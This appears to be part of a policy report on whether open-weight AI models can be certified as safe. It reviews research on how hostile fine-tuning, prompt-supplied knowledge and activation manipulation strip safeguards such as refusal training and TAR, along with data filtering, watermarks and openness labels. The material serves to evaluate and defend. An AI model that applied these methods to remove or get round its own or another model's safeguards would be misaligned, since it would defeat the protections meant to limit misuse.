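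No such scale exists, and real releases don't arrive in even steps. The example still shows that marginal risk is flawed as the only test, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Competition makes this worse, because each developer can point to what its rivals have already published.

If nine models are already public, withholding the tenth avoids only the last 5%, so a developer might argue that marginal risk is still the right comparison for its own decision. All ten developers could have made the same argument, though, and together they would have produced the whole increase. The argument may excuse a single developer, but it is no reason for a certifier or government to rely on marginal risk alone.

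A better reply is to add a fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and did so by asking whether gpt-oss could reach High. An assessor could also compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, so that the tenth release would count as a 63% increase rather than 5%. This corrects the arithmetic, but the assessor still has to justify where the limit lies, which should depend on how well society can cope.

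Defences may also improve between releases. If software companies fix flaws as fast as models learn to find them, a more capable model need not cause more harm. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) therefore proposes checking before a release whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem it enters is ready. The reasoning is sound, but the improvement has to be demonstrated for each threat. Defenders can patch a browser in days, but they have no comparable remedy for a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

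Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which they should stop releasing weights. This is sensible, but one company's review will not control a trend that many companies produce together. Someone would have to keep a shared record, using tests that stay comparable from one release to the next.

### Tests of safeguards can mislead

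A developer could publish weights with more confidence if a worst-case test showed that the model's safeguards survived hostile training. Researchers have proposed many methods for building such safeguards. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined claims that safeguards are durable and found that small changes to a test could reverse its result.

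One study examined RepNoise and TAR, two methods whose inventors had reported strong results. A model protected with RepNoise reportedly still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR was supposed to keep weapons-related knowledge out of a model through as many as 5,000 steps of hostile training.

Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with the original model, code and settings. Their only changes were to shuffle the training examples, which the original code had not done, and to run each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The worst run matters because a real attacker would keep the most harmful copy.

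TAR had the same problem. Its inventors had tested it against three attacks, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which random guessing scores 25%. They reported that two attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied. The attacks succeeded more consistently after modest changes to the training settings or a switch to a widely used training program.

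The safeguard on an early version of the TAR model failed without any further training. The model scored no better than guessing when testers typed the questions in plain form, but it scored above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. The model still had the knowledge, but the plain-form test did not reveal it.

A later version of TAR fixed this, but it often produced nonsense in response to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, with harmful answers on one set rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. An assessor who tested only for hazardous biology would have missed that the model had become less useful and less safe.

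Qi and colleagues examined only two methods on small models, and they credit the methods' inventors with stating their assumptions fairly clearly. Their results show that a single successful test is poor evidence of durability, even when the testers are honest and publish their code, but don't prove that lasting safeguards are impossible. Testing only against fine-tuning is also too narrow. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that someone running a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or internal activity without training it, and at much lower cost.

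### How far current practice falls short

Few developers report tests of this kind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research institute RAND, that most evaluation practices were built around hosted models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose a set of approaches for open-weight models, which they call proportional evaluation. They also reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 and found that only one met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, while most met none.

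That finding doesn't show that the other families are dangerous, and some may be too weak to need much testing. Concordia AI and Z.ai would match the testing to the model's capability. An open release that exceeds the best hosted models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening small projects, but a developer has to do some testing to know which group a model belongs in, and a quick test of the shipped version could put it in the wrong one.

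Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They attribute the shortage of such tests partly to the state of the science, and list four unsolved research problems.

There is no rigorous common test of how well safeguards resist tampering. Existing toolkits cover only some kinds of tampering, and results are hard to compare because researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, amount of data or computing power. Without a common test, developers can also add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

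Researchers also don't know which changes to a model to include in a worst-case estimate. They have mostly studied fine-tuning, but people can also merge a model with others, compress it, remove parts of it or alter its internal activity. Some simple changes may reveal abilities well beyond those the developer advertised. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands that many may still delay an attacker very little.

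Even for a single kind of attack, nobody can try every combination of data and settings, and researchers do not yet know which combinations a good test must include. An assessor with a limited budget therefore has to guess, and Qi and colleagues show that this guess can easily miss the attack that works.

The last problem is the number of models. Sites such as Hugging Face host far more models than anyone can examine by hand, and have trouble finding even those that break the sites' own rules. Worst-case tests are especially expensive because the assessor has to train each model before testing it. For the foreseeable future, these tests will probably cover a few important original models and leave most derivatives untested.

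### What a test report would need to contain

A label or release decision needs a report that others can check. It should begin with the hashes of the exact files the assessors tested. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and say its abilities were similar to the released version's. That is probably good enough for research, but a certificate would need a test of the released files or evidence that the difference didn't matter.

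The report should describe the simulated attacker's skills, data, tools, time and budget, and list which kinds of tampering the testers tried and which they left out. It should give separate results for the shipped model, the model with refusals removed and the model with strengthened abilities. Testers must not count refusals as wrong answers, because that would make a model like gpt-oss appear far less capable than it is. They should run each attack several times and report both the most successful run and the average. If the developer relies on a special safeguard, the report should also describe how it affects ordinary use and responses to other kinds of harmful requests.

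A report on marginal risk should name each comparison model, give the date, and state whether the testers put as much effort into testing those models as the model in question. It should also include a comparison with a fixed earlier date and an absolute limit. The developer should set that limit before seeing the results, so that it can't move the limit to fit the model.

A public report can't include details that would help attackers, but an independent assessor could examine the full methods in confidence and publish a summary, stating who paid for the work and how much access the developer allowed. For the most dangerous capabilities, a second team should try to beat the first team's result before release, because a better attack found later could change the report but couldn't undo the release.

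The report also needs a date and conditions for repeating the tests. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. New attack methods and stronger comparison models should also lead to new tests, even if the model files stay the same.

Qi and colleagues suggest modeling the certificate's wording on the ratings given to burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A certificate for Heron, the imaginary chat model, could state that on a given date a team of five specialists, with a million dollars' worth of computing power and three months, failed to raise its score above a stated level on named tests.

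## Which safeguards still work after the weights are copied?

A developer can earn a certificate like the one imagined for Heron only if the safeguards are in the files that the specialists attack. Most of a hosted model's safeguards are outside the model files. The developer's servers check the user's account, filter the request before passing it to the model, and often filter the answer too. The filters and account checks are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights gets neither. Casper and colleagues point out that even if the developer also publishes its filter, anyone running the model can trivially disable it.

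A label for a hosted service can take filters and monitoring into account, but a label for downloadable weights should describe the model alone. A release protocol can require account checks while the developer hosts the model, but not after the weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore tells developers to focus on measures that take effect before release or that remain in the weights.

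Training determines what a model knows and how it tends to respond, and the weights store both. Refusal is one of these tendencies, and fine-tuning removes it so easily that Thinking Machines Lab does not count it as a durable safeguard in an open release. A gap in the model's knowledge should be harder to get around, because an attacker has to supply the missing information.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

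O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models from scratch with and without certain texts on biology. They used a public set of expert-level questions on subjects such as modifying viruses as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.

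The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used at the end of training. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set and kept those it classified as harmless, so that set lost 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues dropped biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to score each possible answer without being shown the others.

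The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

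O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The stand-in questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would presumably take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle getting that material would be.

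Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A model connected to a search engine could presumably do the same. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much. This is a fair point about a single paper, but it is less convincing if a model can find and combine dozens. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the knowledge may also search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

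Circuit breaking stopped models from using information in the prompt, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Adding false biology to the training data worked no better than filtering alone.

The results come from small models that were weaker than others of their size and had no chat training. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. But according to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.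 They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and developers seldom publish them.

Filtering may also work less well for more capable models and for other dangers. Thinking Machines Lab treats it as an open research question, partly because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. The results for biology may not hold for hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific laboratory findings that appear in relatively few documents, whereas hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and defensive security, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant to write software.

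A release protocol can require data filtering only if it applies before the developer assembles the training data. Filtering is also difficult to certify, because the weights don't show what the developer left out. An assessor would need access to the data and the filter, or would have to rely on attacks like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove that a training run excluded certain material, but these methods currently require far too much computation for a large model.

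### Teaching a model to behave well from the start

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also changed the training data for their 1.7-billion-weight models, but they wanted to change the models' behaviour more than their knowledge. They had a language model rewrite many harmful web pages to explain the harm, rather than simply deleting them, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also added lessons on why such requests are wrong and put a warning tag in harmful passages.

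After ordinary safety training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, much as the tutoring company did with Heron. After that, the model trained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The full method, which also steers the model away from generating text likely to carry the warning tag, lowered it to 8.4%. The steering is done by the software that runs the model, so someone with their own copy can leave that step out.

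Filtering helped in one study and hurt in the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or to try to help with a crime. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* against hostile fine-tuning, and versions trained on filtered data did not consistently resist it better than unfiltered ones. The method therefore looks useful for the tutoring company, which weakens refusals by accident, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone who removes them on purpose.

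### Making safeguards hard to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove deliberately. The best-known early method is TAR, one of the two that Qi and colleagues later re-examined. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a Llama model with eight billion weights. TAR first suppresses the unwanted knowledge using a separate method. It then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how much of the knowledge returns, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats the simulation and adjustment 750 times with a variety of attacks. A second objective penalises changes that damage the model's ordinary abilities.

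In the first results, the model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions across 26 different attacks, where guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%, and a model protected with the best earlier method scored 61.3% after attack. Protection against attacks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer competing on ability. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the protected model still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the original.

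Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that protection varied against attacks unlike those used in training, and later tests by Qi and colleagues confirmed that this was a serious weakness. A model trained to resist a narrow set of attacks may learn to resist only those. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a deeper problem, that training a finished model mostly hides knowledge without erasing it.

Progress since then has been slow. Inventors of new methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the best safeguards, they held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Counts of examples and steps are hard to compare because one step usually covers many examples. The methods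 that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gpt-oss as an example of major developers beginning to adopt techniques that make open models resistant to misuse. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss describes filtered data and worst-case testing but doesn't mention tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports on ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of it, although some developers may use it without saying so. A protocol that required tamper-proof weights would currently forbid every release, but developers can reasonably be required to disclose which protections they tried and how long those withstood attacks by someone other than the developer.

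### Withheld skills, bundled classifiers and watermarks

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose putting sensitive knowledge in removable modules. They give every layer of the model a small module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology modules always learn from it, while the rest of the model does so only some of the time. Deleting those modules removes much of what the model learned about virology. A developer could publish the weights without them and offer the complete model to vetted researchers on its own servers.

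*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data and required one training run instead of five. The deleted knowledge stayed largely absent after hostile fine-tuning, but that attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge. According to a forum summary of the modular pretraining paper, the research is preliminary and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

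Some developers publish a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, alongside their main model. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done so, and OpenAI built one by fine-tuning gpt-oss. A malicious user will not switch it on, but the firm with the homework app wants a filter and may not be able to build a good one. A bundled classifier can therefore prevent accidents and save honest companies work. A label could reasonably report how accurate the classifier is, as long as readers don't take this as a limit on what the weights can do.

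Watermarks and related methods are meant to show where a model or its output came from. Text-generation software adds some watermarks, but a user can skip that step. Developers build others into the weights, either as an unusual response to a chosen input or as a faint pattern in the weights' values. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for identifying a model's output can become undetectable after the model is compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another.

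Researchers can also judge whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights statistically, which doesn't require a watermark. Checking one pair takes little compute, but mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods also deal mainly with models that have a single parent, so they would help little in showing that Heron is an ancestor of the hobbyist's merged model. Where tracing works, it can help enforce a licence or warn users about a flawed ancestor, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a copy.

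The table summarises the evidence as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Does it survive copying? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filters, account checks and monitoring | No, they stay on the developer's servers | Strong |
| Ordinary refusal training | Yes, but fine-tuning easily removes it | Strong |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data | Yes, but users can supply the knowledge again | Moderate for biology in small models, weak for hacking |
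| Safety lessons during initial training | Mostly, after harmless fine-tuning; doubtful against deliberate attack | Limited, from one small model design |
| Tamper-resistant training | Yes, but only for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning | Strong that current methods are fragile |
| Withholding modules with dangerous skills | Yes, since the published copy lacks the module | Preliminary, with only weak attacks tested |
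| Bundled safety classifiers | Only if the user chooses to run them | Strong that they are optional, little on how much harm they prevent |
| Watermarks | Often lost after common changes | Moderate |
| Tracing descent by comparing weights | Often, for models with a single parent | Limited, and untested across a whole platform |

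## What do labels for openness tell a user?

Most open-weight developers publish neither their training data nor the code that filtered it, yet many call their models open source. Critics call this open washing. The Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025), a press release from a group that wants stricter use of "open source", argues that the practice leads users and policymakers to expect transparency that the models don't offer.

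Some claims of openness are easy to judge. In 2025 Proton, a European internet company, launched a chatbot called Lumo and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025), who helps run an index of open models, pointed out that Proton had not said which models Lumo was based on.

A model is harder to label when its developer publishes the weights under a permissive licence but keeps the data and training code. Outsiders can't rebuild such a model or see what it learned from. Sam Johnston, who convenes the Open Source Alliance, argues in the alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* that "for AI, the data is the source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) disagrees. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, people don't necessarily need the training data to modify a finished model, and privacy or copyright law often forbids developers to share it. The OSI thinks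 requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, considers both positions legitimate in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* and doubts that any single definition can satisfy both camps. Whether a user needs the original data depends on what they want to do. A company that only wants to adapt a model can usually manage without it, but an assessor needs it to check a claim about filtering.

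### What the standards require, and who checks

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, and still listed that version when it posted the conference report *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December 2026. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer has to describe all the training data, including any it can't share, explain how it selected, labelled and filtered the data, and say where to get whatever is public or for sale.

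The developer of a medical model may therefore withhold patient records if it describes the records well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients. The same conditions apply to weights published alone, so a developer can't avoid them by calling its release "open source weights".

Nobody awards this label, so in practice developers decide for themselves whether their models qualify. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews licences, but not AI systems or software projects. While the definition was still a draft, volunteers tested it on existing models. Five passed, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI. A few others would probably have passed with different licences, and several failed, including Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The OSI says these results "are not certifications of any kind".

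The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases instead of simply passing or failing them. When Osborne, Abdelmonsef and colleagues (2024) introduced it, they complained that some developers used restrictive licences while claiming to be open source. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the foundation's AI branch, sets out three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card, and a data card that summarises the training data.
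- Class II, Open Tooling Model, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, Open Science Model, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper, and copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A release that lacks any required component doesn't qualify for the class. Each component also needs a licence that permits any use, except the training datasets, which the developer may provide on any terms.

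Developers classify their own models under this framework too. They use an online tool that works out the class from the components they have released and the licences they have chosen. LF AI & Data describes the result as a "self-service score". Developers then record the class in a file they publish with the model. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* mentions plans for badges to certify levels of openness, but a badge based on the developer's own answers would be no more reliable than those answers.

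The Open Weight Definition, which the Open Source Alliance presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, requires much less. Anyone must be able to download, use and redistribute the model without restrictions, fees or permission, but the developer doesn't have to release the training data. It is meant to give companies that keep their data an honest term to use instead of "open source". The text of the standard, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, is marked "Draft v0.1" and names no assessor. Publishers use it to choose a suitable licence and then apply the term themselves.

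### One licence for the whole release

All three standards depend on licences. The Model Openness Framework recommends separate licences for code, data and documents. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, reports that academic researchers who wanted to use the framework had trouble working out which licence belonged on which part. Dolan is a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, which released OpenMDW, a single licence for everything, with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025.

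OpenMDW gives people the copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights to use the model and everything released with it without restriction. Anyone who redistributes the material has to keep the licence and the notices of origin. The licence places no conditions on what the model produces. Users lose their rights if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the material, unless the other side sued first. Version 1.1, released in May 2026, extended this to copyright suits, so a novelist who sued a developer for training on their books would lose the right to use the model.

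Nvidia gave the licence its largest boost. On 28 May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use version 1.1 for future releases in four model families covering language models, robotics, simulation and quantum computing. By mid-August Dolan had counted 19 Nvidia models under it. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a survey on the licence's own website, found 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers using either version at the end of August.

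Dolan submitted version 1.1 of OpenMDW to the OSI for approval on 13 August. Chestek (2026), a lawyer, objected in the public review that users could lose their licence, and possibly their whole business, at the licensor's whim. Fleming (2026) pointed out that people suing over copyright could not use the model to gather evidence for their case. The OSI had not yet decided when Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review* (2026) covered the submission that month. Approval would apply only to the text of the licence. Developers can put OpenMDW on a complete release or on the weights alone, so the licence doesn't show how much they have published.

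### How the standards classify Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's 2026 large language model, shows how far the verdicts can differ. Its weights are licensed under OpenMDW-1.1. Nvidia lists weights, data, a training recipe and evaluation tools for the Nemotron 3 family. The list doesn't show how much of the data is public, but Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* has scored the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For that model, Nvidia disclosed the full mix of training data and shared a substantial part, but not all, of the data. The table is based on the assumption that Ultra's data release was similar.

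| Component | Nvidia's release | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | Open Weight Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, under OpenMDW-1.1 | Required; the OSI must approve the terms | Required for every class; met | Required; met |
| Training and evaluation code | Listed by Nvidia | Required, under an OSI-approved licence | Required for Class II, under an OSI-approved licence | Not required |
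| Training data | Mix disclosed, much of the data shared | Complete description required | All datasets required for Class I; not met | Not required |
| Weights from partway through training | Not listed by Nvidia | Optional | Required for Class I | Not required |
| Verdict | | Unsettled | Probably Class II | Open weight |

The Open Weight Definition gives a clear answer because it depends almost entirely on the licence, but the answer under the Model Openness Framework is less certain. Version 1.0 of the framework's specification requires OSI-approved licences for code, so code released only under OpenMDW would not qualify while the OSI was still reviewing that licence, even though the Linux Foundation backs both the framework and the licence. The specification also calls for the final "optimizer state" (a record that developers use to resume training) where there is one, and Nvidia doesn't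 list it.

Nemotron 3 Ultra meets the Open Source AI Definition only if the OSI approves the licence and Nvidia's description of the data is complete. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether that description is complete. A hospital choosing between models could therefore see three accurate descriptions of Nemotron 3 Ultra and mistake them for a disagreement about the facts.

Muse Spark Open is simpler to classify. *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion on a European open-source forum, notes that Meta released the model's weights on 15 October under a licence with commercial restrictions. Those restrictions rule it out under all three standards, although the release is clearly useful.

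The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large democracies, adopted four categories of AI openness in May. Weights Available AI comes with restrictions on use, while Open Weights AI has an open-source licence. Open Source AI also includes the training code and training data. Developers must describe any data they can't share for legal or technical reasons. Open Source AI with Open Data requires them to share all the training data. The ministers also want anyone who calls an AI "open" to state which components are available.

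The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the text, although its own definition is more lenient about missing data. The categories are non-binding, and the G7 doesn't check how companies use them. RedMonk applied them to 40 models that were at least partly open. Half were Open Weights and half Weights Available, so none qualified for either open-source category. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data and code, because they weren't competitive with the models in its sample.

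### Indices that score openness

Some outside groups score models themselves instead of relying on developers' labels. The Openness Index awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 100. A model can earn up to six points for access to its weights and their licence, six for its training data, and six for its methods and code. In early December 2026, 14 models from the Allen Institute for AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models shared the top score of 89. Each had 16 points and lost the other two because the licence on its data required attribution. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had 15 points, for a score of 83. An earlier Nemotron model scored 67 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index a year before. Hosted models such as OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 6.

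The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assesses about 120 systems on 14 criteria, including whether the developer has documented its hardware and published a peer-reviewed paper. In the version of 27 August 2026, YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, ranks first, the Swiss model Apertus second, OLMo fourth and Proton's Lumo last. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, earlier models from two leading Chinese open-weight developers, are in the lower half.

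These indices are more independent than a class that developers declare for themselves, and they agree on many of the most open models. But their rankings also depend on what they count, since a peer-reviewed paper raises a model's score in one index but not in the other. Artificial Analysis works from what developers publish, so it can confirm that a dataset is online but would have difficulty detecting that a developer had left something off its list.

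### Should anyone certify openness?

Members of the OSI's forum have debated whether to introduce formal certification. In *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, one contributor expected that most developers could certify themselves without much controversy and that only borderline cases would need outside judgement. The contributor suggested a form that takes about five minutes, checks the licence on each component and adds the model to a public register. Over time, newcomers could also use the register to see what a good release looks like.

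Another contributor to the same discussion was more concerned, because EU law exempts open-source models from some requirements and so gives companies a reason to claim the label. The contributor quoted an earlier paper's warning that deciding how much companies must disclose about their training data would "literally become a million dollar question", and wanted open-source organisations to take part in certification.

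Others doubt that there should be a single definition to certify against. In *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025), Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, says that levels of openness for each component would be more workable than a definition written by a small group. The G7 has since taken a similar approach.

Self-declaration seems adequate for claims that anyone can check. If a developer falsely claims that its weights and code are available under a certain licence, people will find out when they try to download them. Descriptions of training data are harder to check, because outsiders can't tell from the weights whether a developer has left out an embarrassing source. Companies also have more reason to be vague about training data than about anything else they disclose. If the OSI or anyone else were to certify one thing, it should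 probably be the description of the training data, and the assessor would need confidential access to that data.

### What openness labels leave out

None of these labels shows whether releasing the model was safe. The OSI says its definition doesn't enforce responsible development, which it treats as a separate issue. The Model Openness Framework requires developers to publish test results but lets them choose what to test, so a model could reach Class I without any safety tests. It recommends, but doesn't require, that the model card discuss risks. Because an open licence has to allow any use, a developer that forbids using its model for weapons loses the label.

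Publishing the training data and filtering code makes claims about filtering easier to check. But Artificial Analysis acknowledges that developers may have safety reasons to withhold information, so it doesn't treat any particular score on its index as ideal.

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that openness has little to do with safety testing. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI disclosed very little about the model beyond its weights and a permissive licence. The model ranks about halfway down the European index. Yet OpenAI put it through hostile fine-tuning tests, which few other developers report doing.

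## Can a voluntary label vouch for the safety of an open-weight model?

As of early December 2026, there is no known safety label made for open-weight models, so a hospital choosing a model can't look for one that sums up its safety tests. Developers publish their own results, if they publish any. OpenAI described its adversarial tests of gpt-oss in a research paper. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Both companies may have judged their releases safe, but outsiders had no common standard to check them against.

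Existing voluntary certificates for AI cover things such as how a company manages its AI work, how a service treats its users, or where the training data came from. Open-weight developers can obtain some of them. A buyer who sees one beside a model could easily assume that somebody has tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the certificates don't cover such testing.

### What existing certificates cover

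ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and regularly review its own procedures. An outside certification company audits the organisation. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the organisation stops meeting the standard.

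IBM announced in 2025 that its open-weight Granite family had achieved this certificate. The standard covers the management behind the models, so the certificate shows that a company documents and reviews its processes, but not how its models behave under attack. SimeonOnSecurity, a security blog, compares it with ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, whose holders still suffer break-ins.

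The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, awards a similar badge for organisational governance, which the chip company AMD holds. It has also designed a more specific certificate. RAI Institute's *Announcing the Release of Our Whitepaper, Certification Guidebook, and Scheme Sample* describes an assessment with 89 scored questions, which the institute adapts to particular uses of AI such as lending or medical diagnosis. A bank could use this assessment for its loan system, but a general-purpose model that anyone can download has no particular use for the assessor to examine.

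The Digital Trust Label, from a foundation called the Swiss Digital Initiative, covers a digital product or service. According to *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), outside auditors check the product against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A separate committee of auditing experts reviews their report, and the company must fix any problems before it receives the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

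The firm with the homework app could apply for a label like this, whichever model the app uses. The model's developer could not apply for a label covering only the weights, because the criteria include encrypting users' data in transit and keeping the service running, which both depend on whoever runs the model. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents, also applies to products in use.

Fairly Trained, another non-profit, certifies only that a model's developer had the right to use the training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or supplied under a contract for training. The developer also needs a reliable way to check its data sources and record what it used. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission and repeats the review every year. The published requirements include no procedure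 for withdrawing a certificate between reviews.

The scheme started in January 2024 with nine companies, most of which made music generators. Later that year it certified KL3M, a small language model for legal work whose weights are now public, so an open-weight model can qualify. The scheme's requirements cover derivatives better than most schemes' do. A company that builds on another developer's open model must show that the original model's training data meets the same rules, so it can't get a certificate just for the data it added. Few companies could show this for today's leading open-weight models, because the developers of those models don't disclose enough about their training data.

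A Fairly Trained certificate has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. A model trained entirely on properly licensed virology papers could pass.

The Appia Foundation may come closer to certifying models themselves. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that Appia would write public specifications for assessing AI models, systems and applications, turning broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can test. Assessors would check a company only against the parts relevant to its role, and businesses that build on a model would receive the evidence about it. If a laboratory had assessed Heron, for example, the homework firm could reuse the results without paying for the same tests again.

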